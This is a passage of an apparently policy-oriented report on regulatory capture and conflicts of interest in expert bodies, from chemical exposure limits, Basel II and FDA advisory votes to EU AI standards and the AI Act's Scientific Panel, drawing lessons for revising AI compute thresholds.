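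By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was out of date, because it measured newer processors badly and did not account for clusters. The President could not simply drop it, since the law that required him to justify increases also specified the unit. There was also no neutral replacement. The State Department reported that industry experts thought one candidate would favour some vendors over others. The government moved to a new unit, Weighted TeraFlops, in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully met the law's requirements. If legislators let a body revise a number but fix the unit in law, the body may end up adjusting a measure that no longer tracks anything they care about.

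### Limits on chemicals in workplace air

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of specialists in workplace health, most of them from government and universities. Its committee on chemicals publishes Threshold Limit Values, the concentrations in the air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The committee has no legal power, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has turned many of its limits into law.

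Company scientists could take part as consultants, and *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) found that some of them had the main responsibility for setting limits on their own employers' products. Unpublished letters and data from companies were important in setting the limits for 104 substances and were the only documented basis for 15. Castleman and Ziem mostly failed to get copies of this material, so outsiders could not tell whether it supported the limits.

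Castleman and Ziem later found evidence of intent as well. Their 1994 paper, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quotes a 1966 memo from the chemical company Du Pont on the importance of sending the ACGIH data, particularly where Du Pont thought the existing limit was "too low". A company that sends data mainly when it wants a looser limit can bias the resulting limit even if every figure is accurate.

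In 1990 the researchers Roach and Rappaport tested the limits against the committee's own references. In the 1976 edition of the committee's documentation, they found 158 pairs of figures from studies of people, each giving an exposure and the share of those exposed who suffered ill effects. In most of the studies where exposure was at or below the limit, some people had been harmed. The limits were strongly related to the exposures the studies had measured, but had little relation to how many people fell ill.

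Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had tended to set chemical exposure limits at levels that industry was thought able to achieve. Suppose that 5% of workers fall ill at a factory that exposes them to 10 parts per million of one chemical, and 30% fall ill at a factory that exposes them to 100 parts per million of another. A committee concerned only with health would set both limits below the measured exposures, and the second one much further below. Roach and Rappaport found a pattern closer to limits of 10 and 100 parts per million.

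Most revisions made the limits stricter, sometimes cutting them to a tenth. Industry could still have captured the process, because a limit that follows industry practice falls whenever factories get cleaner. Such a limit can become stricter every few years without protecting anyone who was not already safe. An AI panel could repeat the mistake by setting a threshold just above most existing models, reasoning that their developers have managed without the extra duties.

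A former chairman of the committee defended the limits by claiming that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious harm at exposures within them. The studies that Roach and Rappaport collected appear to contradict this, although the two sides may have disagreed about what counts as serious. A better defence is that the manufacturer was the only source of data for some products. If the committee had refused to use company letters, those 15 substances might have had no limit.

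The lack of an ACGIH limit could matter as much as a weak one. When OSHA updated its legal limits in 1989, it left out 42 substances for which the government's research institute had recommended limits, solely because the ACGIH had not set any. For the 59 substances where the two could be compared, OSHA's limit was typically two and a half times the institute's. A federal appeals court struck down the whole update in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, so using the ACGIH's numbers saved OSHA less work than it had hoped.

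The ACGIH published operating guidelines for the committee in 1989, a year after Castleman and Ziem's first article. It has since stated that it bases its limits on health alone and ignores cost and feasibility. In 2004 a trade association of solvent makers sued it over a proposed limit that the association thought too strict. The lawsuit suggests that companies could no longer count on getting their way inside the committee, though it does not show that the new limits are right.

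### Banks' own risk models in Basel II

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision rewrote the international rules on bank capital between 1998 and 2004. Its members came from the central banks and supervisors of about a dozen rich countries, and no commercial banker sat on it.

Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A company loan of $100 million had a weight of 100% and required $8 million of capital, while government bonds had a weight of zero and required none. The weights were crude. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as one to a shaky company, so banks had a reason to lend to the shaky one and charge it more interest.

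The second agreement, Basel II, let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, while smaller banks had to use standard weights linked to credit ratings. The Committee had said at the outset that the new rules should at least maintain the overall level of capital. But in one official trial, the minimum requirement for banks using the most advanced models fell by 15.5% on average. In another, it fell by up to 26.7% for banks using those models and rose by 1.7% for banks using the standard weights.

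Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes this to capture by large international banks, and argues that they succeeded because they reached regulators before other groups did. By November 1997, before the Committee had announced a revision, the Institute of International Finance, which lobbies for those banks, was already asking regulators to accept banks' internal models. Its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during most of its work on Basel II and gave the institute unusual access from the start. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve reported in 1998 that the models were not ready, and the Committee's first draft discussed them in only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, every member of the Committee had accepted their use.

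Small banks and developing countries objected after the second draft appeared in 2001. By then large banks had spent heavily on the new systems and regulators were under pressure to finish. Lall thinks acting early matters most when the result needs no meaningful ratification, because a legislature that can reject an agreement gives latecomers a second chance.

The Committee also cut the weights for securitised assets, which are bundles of loans that a bank sells in slices. Its first draft gave the safest slices a weight of 20%, so a bank would have needed $1.6 million of capital to hold a $100 million slice. After industry groups complained, the weight for large banks fell to 7%, which reduced the capital needed to $560,000. Slices with good ratings later caused some of the largest losses of the financial crisis. A former Committee member told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for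 the trading book", meaning the assets that banks hold for trading. The former member said the industry had convinced regulators that these assets were safer than they were.

That confession fits honest persuasion as well as capture. Regulators had their own reasons for wanting models, since rules that followed risk more closely would have removed the reward for choosing risky borrowers. They also tried to protect the level of capital by multiplying the models' results by 1.06 and limiting how far requirements could fall in the first years. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, examined the lobbying through archives and interviews and argues that the banks' extensive access did not always bring them influence. Lall's summary of Basel II covers four industry requests, all of which succeeded, so it doesn't show how often the banks lost.

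*The Political Economy of Basle II* calls the persuasion of regulators by better-informed bankers "a capture of minds". It suggests judging the rules by comparing where they apply with where markets fail, which does not require knowing anyone's motives. Basel II does badly on this test because it required little capital against securitised assets at a time when banks were moving risk into them. The comparison can reveal a bad rule, but it cannot show whether bankers caused it or regulators made the mistake on their own.

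After the crisis, the banks' institute estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the main rich economies by 3.1%. The Committee's own study estimated a reduction of 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The Committee more than doubled the core minimum, from 2% to 4.5%, but Lall still counts this as a failure because economists at the Bank of England thought the best level was far higher. In 2017, after 13 years and a financial crisis, the Committee also limited the advantage banks gained from internal models, ruling that the models could not reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation.

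### The European committee on AI standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European technical standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, sets no compute thresholds, but its standards will specify in detail what makers of high-risk AI systems have to do. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers.

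For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. News coverage repeated the 55% figure, including Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

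The figure is uncertain because it doesn't cover the whole committee. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. If there were exactly 300, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on who the other 157 were. The figure may also overstate that share, because people who sell advice on AI standards have more reason than most to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

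The European Commission at first accepted that industry was in the majority and defended this as natural for highly technical standards. Later, replying to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, it cited a questionnaire of the committee's experts in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. This result and Corporate Europe Observatory's list could both be accurate, because companies account for only 38% of the list without the consultancies, and a self-employed consultant might well have ticked "independent" on the form. Outsiders can't check, because the Commission holds no record of whom the experts work for and the committee's code of conduct stops members from naming one another.

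A headcount is a poor guide to influence anyway. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work there and at most five wrote the text. Another expert described people from seven countries agreeing with one another in a meeting, all of whom turned out to have the same line manager. Civil society groups with official status can speak but not vote, since votes belong to national delegations, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of those. (A delegation leader has to follow the position that the national body has agreed.)

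The committee's defenders can point to a dispute that large technology companies lost. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committees, the companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with risks to a company, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission agreed and ruled the standard unsuitable, but the dispute delayed work on that topic by more than a year.

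Other groups hold some important positions. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the one on inclusiveness. Commission officials attend meetings, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts and found many problems. On this evidence, large companies have an advantage in JTC 21, but nobody has shown that they captured it.

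By the end of 2025 the more urgent problem was delay. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments on drafts. Anyone in a member country can comment during the public stage, but short deadlines favour organisations that already have staff working on the subject. According to The National Law Review, EU legislators in July 2026 postponed the duties that the standards support, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The postponement gave companies the extra time some had wanted, whether or not anyone had deliberately slowed the committee.

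### What the worse outcomes have in common

The worst results were the 2002 export increase, the chemical limits that followed industry practice, and the capital relief in Basel II. Industry membership does not explain them. The Basel Committee had no industry members and gave large banks much of what they wanted, while JTC 21 had dozens of industry members and rejected the standard that large companies preferred.

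In all three cases, though, someone could have checked the companies' claims before the decision. GAO disproved the claim about Itanium servers by contacting ten manufacturers. Roach and Rappaport needed only the studies that the chemicals committee had cited. Central bank economists had warned the Basel Committee about internal models two years before its members accepted the models. JTC 21 did better on ISO/IEC 42001 because people who did not work for the companies compared the standard's text with the law while they could still reject the standard.

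Each body also missed a stated aim without any immediate consequence. Congress had required the President to report on three things, the ACGIH had promised to protect nearly all workers, and the Basel Committee had committed to maintaining the level of capital. GAO could publish its criticism but could not stop an increase. A stated aim gives critics a standard for judging a revision, but it will not prevent a revision that falls short unless someone has the power to send the proposal back.

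The people who stood to lose from the change joined the debate late or not at all. Small banks joined after the main choice had been made, and few factory workers could have commented on an unpublished letter from Du Pont. Nobody had a commercial reason to argue for a lower export threshold.

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often a body with the same weaknesses gets a limit right. They also give little reason to exclude companies. The technical committee's correct warning about clusters came from people who built computers, and a chemicals committee without company data would have left some workers with no limit.

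## What happened on scientific advisory panels

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a larger and less selective sample than those famous cases. Their members are outside experts, mostly doctors and scientists, who discuss drugs in public and often vote on whether to recommend approval. The votes are on record, as are many of the members' ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare the two.

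### Votes on American drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie to an affected company. Voters had such ties in 28% of their appearances, most often consulting fees or investments. The FDA excluded committee members from a meeting for a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

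At 76 of the meetings, the researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Voters with any tie were about 10% more likely to favour the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had none. That estimate comes from only 23 meetings, because no comparison is possible when the vote is unanimous or nobody on the committee has a tie. Excluding the voters with ties would have moved the margin against the drug at 31 meetings and toward it at eight, but it would not have changed any of the results.

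A 2005 FDA advisory meeting on three painkillers, the COX-2 inhibitors, shows that financial ties can matter more than Lurie and colleagues found. Voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for voters without conflicts. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues did not include this meeting because it fell outside their study period, and the FDA had in any case classed it as a general meeting.

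Pham-Kanter's later and much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On average, 13% of participants had an interest in a company whose product was under review, according to The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, the company applying for approval. The chance was 63% for members with ties to the sponsor alone, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any competitor.

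Differences of that size rarely decide a vote. Suppose that 12 members of a 13-member committee each independently have a 52% chance of voting yes. The last member decides the result only when the others split six to six, which happens about 22% of the time. If a tie to industry raises that member's chance of voting yes from 52% to 63%, it changes the outcome at about 2.5% of meetings (0.22 × 0.11). Real members hear the same evidence and influence one another, so close votes are probably rarer. Industry ties are more likely to change the outcome when many members have them, as ten voters did at the COX-2 meeting.

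### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors. The two studies differ on which ties matter.

| Tie | Lurie and colleagues | Pham-Kanter |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | No clear difference (11 meetings) | 63% chance of voting for the sponsor if this was the member's only tie |
| To a competitor | 20% more likely to vote for the drug (18 meetings) | Not reported separately |
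| To both | Not reported separately | No clear difference |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | Not reported separately | 84% chance of voting for the sponsor |

A panel member whose only tie is to the drug's sponsor gains nothing if the panel rejects the drug. A member who also advises a competitor has money or goodwill at stake with both companies, and can risk annoying one of them. Companies may also hire such a person for general skill, whereas a sponsor probably chooses its own advisory board partly from people who already like its drug.

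This doesn't explain why Lurie and colleagues found that people with ties to competitors favoured the drug, since someone voting purely for a competitor's benefit would have opposed it. They suggest that any tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry, and that the FDA may already have screened out the people with the most troubling ties to sponsors. Their study also covered only 11 meetings, so it could easily have missed a real effect of sponsor ties. Pham-Kanter's much larger sample is better evidence on that point.

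An AI threshold has no single sponsor, since it affects every developer whose models are near it. An expert who advises only one developer might favour a number just above that company's largest model. Advising two developers, one on each side of the proposed number, could offset that temptation, but not an interest both clients share, such as a higher threshold that spares them both the cost of compliance. A revising body should therefore consider what an expert's clients want as well as how many there are.

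### What votes cannot show

Neither study can show that a financial tie caused a vote. If sponsors choose to pay advisers who already think well of their drugs, those advisers would vote the same way without the money. Separating the two explanations would require something like randomly assigning consulting contracts to advisers, or committee members to drugs.

*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that panel members with financial ties may also have more expertise. Companies want to hire the people who know most, and those people may be better at recognising a good drug. If members with ties often vote in sponsors' favour, that could reflect skill, bias or both. To tell which, researchers would need to find out how often each member was wrong by following the drugs for years after the vote. Even then, they would learn little about rejected drugs that never reached patients.

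The result can also depend on what counts as a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow measure. Under a broader measure, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. The experts' characteristics, including their level of expertise, explained their votes better than their finances did.

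Cooper and Golec also found that excluding members with conflicts of interest made the committees less expert and increased the number of votes for approval. A rule meant to reduce industry's influence may have made the committees more lenient toward industry, perhaps because less expert members spotted fewer faults in an application. However, the extra votes for approval could have been correct, and this is a single study.

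A respected member with a tie might also persuade colleagues who have none, and a comparison of individuals at the same meeting would miss this. Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with more conflicts voted more favourably and found no relationship. But the drugs, chairs and press coverage also differed between meetings, which could have hidden one.

That study covered only ties that members had declared. People with the largest interests may have already been excluded or may never have accepted an invitation, so the modest differences in voting do not show that it would be safe to stop screening. No one will be able to repeat the study for AI thresholds soon, because the FDA's committees produced thousands of votes in 15 years, while a body that revises a threshold every two years would make only seven or eight decisions in that time.

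### The FDA's policy on industry employees

These studies mostly concern outside experts with ties to companies, rather than the companies' own employees. In April 2025 the FDA announced a policy that bars employees of companies it regulates from serving as official committee members wherever the law allows such a ban. These employees may still attend meetings and present their views, and the FDA can make rare exceptions to the ban when nobody else has the necessary scientific expertise.

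The restriction affects votes less than it might seem. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that industry representatives on the committees that review opioids, for example, have no vote. Federal law also requires an industry representative on certain committees, including those that advise on new drugs. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 study under a different name, guessed in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* that the FDA might be able to remove industry representatives only from committees that existed before a 1997 law.

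The larger change was that the committees mostly stopped meeting. Commissioner Martin Makary, who announced the policy, and a senior colleague cut back on meetings soon after taking office, and at one point the FDA went nine months without one. Both had left by the summer of 2026, and their successors called more meetings. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reported in July that the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members. A former FDA official who once oversaw the committees said that filling every seat would not ensure they had the right people.

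On 30 September 2026, the FDA began a nationwide search for scientific members and consumer representatives. Its announcement did not mention industry seats or withdraw the 2025 policy (FDA, 2026). The EU's Scientific Panel likewise excludes developers' employees.

Industry money can also reach a committee through the members who represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings held from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that had taken money from a drug company that year. At 11%, the group had taken money from the sponsor of the drug under review. They did not test whether the money affected votes. An AI panel that adds seats for civil society would have the same reason to ask who funds those members'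 organisations.

### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food and animal feed, including those from pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops. Its scientific panels assess the evidence, and the Commission and member states generally decide what to allow. The dispute over its experts has lasted more than a decade, and much of it concerns which of them count as independent.

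In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined how EFSA and the EU agencies for medicines, chemicals and aviation safety managed conflicts of interest. It concluded that none of the four did so adequately, although EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced policies (FoodNavigator's *Best of a bad bunch* (2012)). The auditors urged all four to screen candidates better before appointing them. EFSA replied that it already followed many of the recommendations (EUbusiness' *Food safety watchdog among four slammed by EU court*).

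A year later the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that 58% of the 209 scientists on EFSA's panels had direct or indirect links with industries the agency regulated. EFSA rejected the allegation that loopholes in its policy threatened the integrity of its advice (Chemistry World's *European Food Safety Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes in rules governing conflicts*). The group repeated the exercise in 2017 and found that 46% of 211 experts had financial conflicts of interest (Corporate Europe Observatory's *Nearly half the experts from the European Food Safety Authority* (2017)).

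The fall from 58% to 46% could mean that EFSA had recruited more independent people, or that experts had left more out of their declarations. The campaigners themselves raised the second possibility, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017). More declarations than before had contained too little information for the campaigners to assess.

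EFSA objected to the campaigners' test for conflicts of interest as well as their count. It said that the test would apparently exclude experts who worked for or were affiliated with several well-respected scientific institutes, and that it treated merely attending an industry-sponsored event as grounds for exclusion (NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017)). Under that test, EFSA would have had to replace about 97 of the 211 experts on its 2017 panels. Neither side showed whether EFSA could have found that many replacements.

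Lurie and colleagues studied 16 American advisory committees and found that experts had conflicts in 10% of appearances on the committee for reproductive health drugs but 51% on the one for anaesthetics. The figure was 20% or lower on seven of the committees, which the researchers took as a sign that a determined agency can assemble panels largely free of conflicts. But anaesthetics may have had fewer experts without industry ties, and the same could be true of frontier AI.

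EFSA's management board adopted tighter independence rules in June 2017. The rules bar people from a panel if they have worked for or advised a company on the panel's subject within the past two years, and limit how much of an expert's research money may come from the private sector. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) had predicted that the reform would probably fail to make the agency independent of the food industry. An evaluation sent to the board in December 2023 judged the system robust and the level of independence satisfactory.

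GMWatch, a group that opposes genetically modified and gene-edited crops, reported that almost half of the 16 members of a new panel on genetically modified organisms had helped develop such plants, and that five had applied for patents on them. Patent holders have a stake in lenient rules, but scientists also learn what can go wrong with a plant by developing it. AI panels will face the same difficulty with people who have trained large models.

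None of these counts compares the experts' ties with the advice they gave, so they are weaker evidence of bias than the American voting studies. They do show how an agency can lose public confidence without anyone proving that its advice was wrong. An AI panel would benefit from deciding which ties are disqualifying before critics count how many of its members have ties to industry.

### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

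Industry experts appear to have made one set of international limits stricter. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it required rich countries only to halve their production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the 1990s. Governments promised to review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments.

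The first technology assessment, in 1989, concluded that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of these CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has carried out the assessments since 1990, with committees for uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Many of the experts came from companies that made or used the chemicals.

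Some of those companies stood to gain from a faster end to CFCs. Large producers such as DuPont were developing substitutes, which would sell much better once cheap CFCs disappeared. Electronics companies used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards but made no money from the solvent, so when AT&T and Northern Telecom found other ways to clean boards, or ways to avoid cleaning them, they had little reason to hide this. A producer who claimed that no alternative existed could expect a customer or a competitor to disagree.

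The experts also knew things that an outsider would have struggled to find out. Fire-protection specialists knew that companies released much of their halon, a fire-extinguishing gas, during tests and training, so companies could cut emissions without leaving buildings unprotected. The specialists also knew how much halon existing equipment held. In 1993 governments rejected every request to keep producing halons in rich countries in 1994, because alternatives would cover most needs and recycled gas could cover the rest.

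The panel reported what was technically and economically feasible, and governments set the limits. Governments had already agreed that emissions had to fall, so panel members could concentrate on how quickly each use could change, which engineers can judge better than diplomats. Edward Parson's history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives these assessments much of the credit for how quickly the limits tightened.

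Other factors also helped the phase-out. New evidence in 1988 linked CFCs more firmly to ozone loss, the United States began taxing them in 1990, and a fund paid for changes in poorer countries. It is hard to say how much slower the phase-out would have been without industry experts, but it is clearer that they did not prevent it.

Their presence may also have influenced which substitutes were adopted. Chemical companies had hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to sell, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which avoid both problems, reached the German market in 1993 after Greenpeace worked with a manufacturer in the former East Germany. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty again to phase down HFCs. Companies with substitutes to sell can help a panel judge whether a chemical can be phased out, but their advice on what should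 replace it is less reliable.

### The exemptions for methyl bromide

The same treaty and panel had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries were to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use counted as critical if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative was available. Growers applied to their governments, which passed requests on to the treaty's members. A committee of the panel reviewed the requests before the members decided whether to grant them.

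For 2005, the United States asked to use about 39% as much methyl bromide as it had used in 1991. Governments could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold a special one in March 2004. They allowed the United States 35%, with new production of up to 30% and the rest from stocks. A ban was supposed to take effect in 2005, but the limit on new American production stayed at 30%, the same as in 2003 and 2004.

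No single product could replace methyl bromide everywhere. The alternatives worked differently depending on crop, soil and climate, and some were restricted for health reasons. A company could show in a laboratory that a circuit board was clean, but a grower in Florida could reasonably doubt that the results of a field trial in Spain would hold on their farm. Much of the evidence on whether an alternative was practical came from growers and the researchers who worked with them. Growers also had a reason to report that alternatives failed, because an exemption depended on those failures.

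Governments still made the decisions, but this was a weaker safeguard than it had been for CFCs. The American government presented the growers' case and also took part in the negotiations, where members normally decide by consensus. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the exemptions protected the competitive position of American growers, particularly California's strawberry industry, at the expense of the treaty's aim.

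American requests for exemptions shrank over the following years, and the last covered 2016. In 2004 the treaty's members revised the committee's procedures and asked it to explain its recommendations more fully. Some of the early requests may have been justified, since farmers need time to adapt. Even so, the schedule called for the use to end in 2005, and a review that relied heavily on those who wanted to keep the chemical took more than a decade to end it.

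### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

Some AI companies might gain from a lower threshold. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly could comply at little extra cost, while its competitors would have to pay for the same testing. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 even though the law would cover it. Companies that sell testing or monitoring services would gain customers if more developers had to evaluate their models. Like the electronics companies, they could also testify that a duty is practical because they already carry it out.

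The comparison with CFCs is weaker in other ways. A CFC user could remove the cause of the harm by switching to another solvent, but an AI developer has no obvious substitute for a powerful model that is equally capable but not dangerous. Most developers would still save money from a higher threshold. A developer that asks for a lower one may want to burden smaller rivals, the motive Stigler described. Its support is therefore weaker evidence that the rule is good than a circuit board cleaned without CFCs was that CFCs were unnecessary.

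How well competitors can check one another depends on the question. Engineers at several developers know how to count training compute, how long an evaluation takes and roughly what it costs. If one company told a revising body that a standard set of tests would take a year, another could reply that it runs them in a month. Anyone with enough skill can also test a model released for download, but claims about unreleased models are hard for rivals to check.

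Political bodies keep the final decision in both the EU and California, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. Governments may favour local companies, as France and Germany did over the EU threshold and the United States did over methyl bromide. A national government might defend a request that favours local companies more strongly than any company employee on a panel could.

The AI laws also leave more of the goal undecided than was the case for ozone. When the ozone panel was working, governments had already agreed to reduce the chemicals and needed to know how fast they could. A body revising an AI threshold has to judge how dangerous the models near that threshold are and how much cost the danger justifies. Industry experts on such a body would therefore influence the goal as well as advise on how to reach it.

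Developers' engineers are therefore likely to be most useful on narrow practical questions, particularly if the body asks several competitors and publishes their answers. Deciding whether models below a proposed threshold are safe enough to exempt is closer to deciding whether growers could manage without methyl bromide. The companies with the best evidence benefit from one answer, so a revising body most needs independent testing on this question.

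## Conflict-of-interest rules and what they cost

Experts have to interpret even independent test results, so a revising body must decide which ties make an expert unsuitable. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's judgement, or that people could reasonably suspect of doing so. A body can require experts to declare their ties, ask them to withdraw from a particular matter (recusal), or keep them out altogether (exclusion). Exclusion is the surest method, but it can also make the body lose the most expertise, because companies tend to hire and fund the people who know most about their products.

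### What members of the Scientific Panel must declare

Applicants to the EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, had to complete the declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission rejected any application with an incomplete form. Applicants had to list:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work in the past five years for any organisation with an interest in the panel's field
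- decision-making roles in such an organisation, or votes on its scientific advisory board, in the same period
- research support in the past five years, whether it went to them or to their institution, and whether or not it was money
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company with an interest in the field, or at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
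- expert testimony on behalf of an organisation, and posts in which they defended an opinion on AI
- relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, children and parents

Donated compute counts as research support, so a professor has to declare a developer's free computing credits even if only her colleagues used them. Members must also report upcoming activities, so one who accepts a job at a developer while drafting an opinion on a threshold should tell the Commission before starting.

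The form has no space for amounts. Computing credits worth €2,000 and €2 million could look the same in a declaration. The €10,000 limit applies to each company separately, so an expert with €9,000 invested in each of five developers would have €45,000 at stake but could answer "no" to the question about investments. (A final question about anything else that might undermine the expert's independence could still catch this.)

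The European Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies on the panel's web page. It told applicants that it would take technical steps to keep their declarations out of search results. This protects family members, whose finances may be included, but a journalist who searches for a member's name together with a developer's may never see the declaration.

### Past jobs, shares, grants and compute

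Article 10 of the panel's regulation bars members from having a job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if it "could affect" their independence. The call for applications drops that condition and bans any such job or contract from the date of application. Applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026, so anyone who came from a developer had left that job at least eight months before the announcement. The regulation has no waiting period, so this gap was a side effect of a slow appointment process.

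The table shows how the regulation and the form treat common ties.

| Tie | Expressly barred during the term? | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a developer | Yes | Yes |
| Personal consulting contract with a developer | Yes, if it could affect independence | Yes |
| Job at a developer that ended before the application | No | Yes, if within five years |
| Shares in a developer | No | Yes, above €10,000 or with 5% of votes |
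| Research grant or donated compute from a developer | Only if it involves a contract with the expert that could affect independence | Yes, if within five years |
| Developer's contract with the expert's employer | No | Probably, depending on what the contract covers |

Several panel members have ties that the rules allow. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither tie is evidence of wrongdoing. The European Commission advertised the panel's experience in frontier AI and industry when it announced the appointments. A stricter rule would have made it harder to recruit people who have seen how developers work.

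The words "which could affect" also prevent some absurd results. Under the AI Act, a public body can be a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A university that built an AI tutor for its students might qualify, and the call's wording, taken literally, would then exclude all its professors. The regulation lets the Commission ignore harmless ties like these, but the Commission also decides which ties are harmless.

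According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft of the rules required experts to have no conflicts of interest, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers. The final text does not expressly count work for think tanks or copyright owners against an expert.

That summary probably overstates the change. Members must still declare any interest that people could reasonably think compromises them, and the Commission can act on what they declare. (The summary also suggests that the chair no longer needs the Commission's endorsement, but under the regulation the Commission appoints the chair.) The Commission seems to have replaced a ban on all conflicts with a ban on the most obvious ones and a case-by-case assessment of the rest. As a result, a paid adviser to a small AI company may have to give up the contract, while a paid adviser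 to authors who are suing AI companies only has to declare theirs.

### Who assesses the declarations

The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest" (Article 68, as copied on ai-act-law.eu). Commission departments review each declaration of interests, and the AI Office checks public sources such as the applicant's publications. A declared interest is not automatically a conflict. If the departments find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the expert or impose restrictions, such as excluding the expert from drafting, from discussing an agenda item, or from voting. During the expert's term, the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office helps run, looks for and manages new conflicts.

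The most serious sanction in the regulation is dismissal, which is optional. If a member is dismissed, the Commission appoints a replacement, normally from the reserve list. The regulation does not provide for fines and has no rule on what happens to an opinion that a dismissed member helped to write.

The AI Office assesses the independence of the people who advise it. Suppose two advisers had both consulted for developers four years ago, and one wanted a higher threshold and the other a lower one. If the Office recused only the adviser it disagreed with, outsiders might not notice, because the Commission has to publish advisers' declarations of interest but not its assessment of them. The Office could avoid suspicion by publishing a short reason for each recusal.

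Recusals can also make it harder to pass a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model. An alert needs a majority of the members, which is 31 out of 60. If 12 members recused themselves but still counted toward the total, the alert would need 31 of the other 48 votes, or about 65%, so each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against it. A developer could then weaken the panel by giving grants to many universities, since support for a member's institution can create a conflict even if the member never asked for it. The panel could prevent this in its rules of procedure by counting only the members who are free to vote, if the regulation allows it.

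### The UN panel's private disclosures

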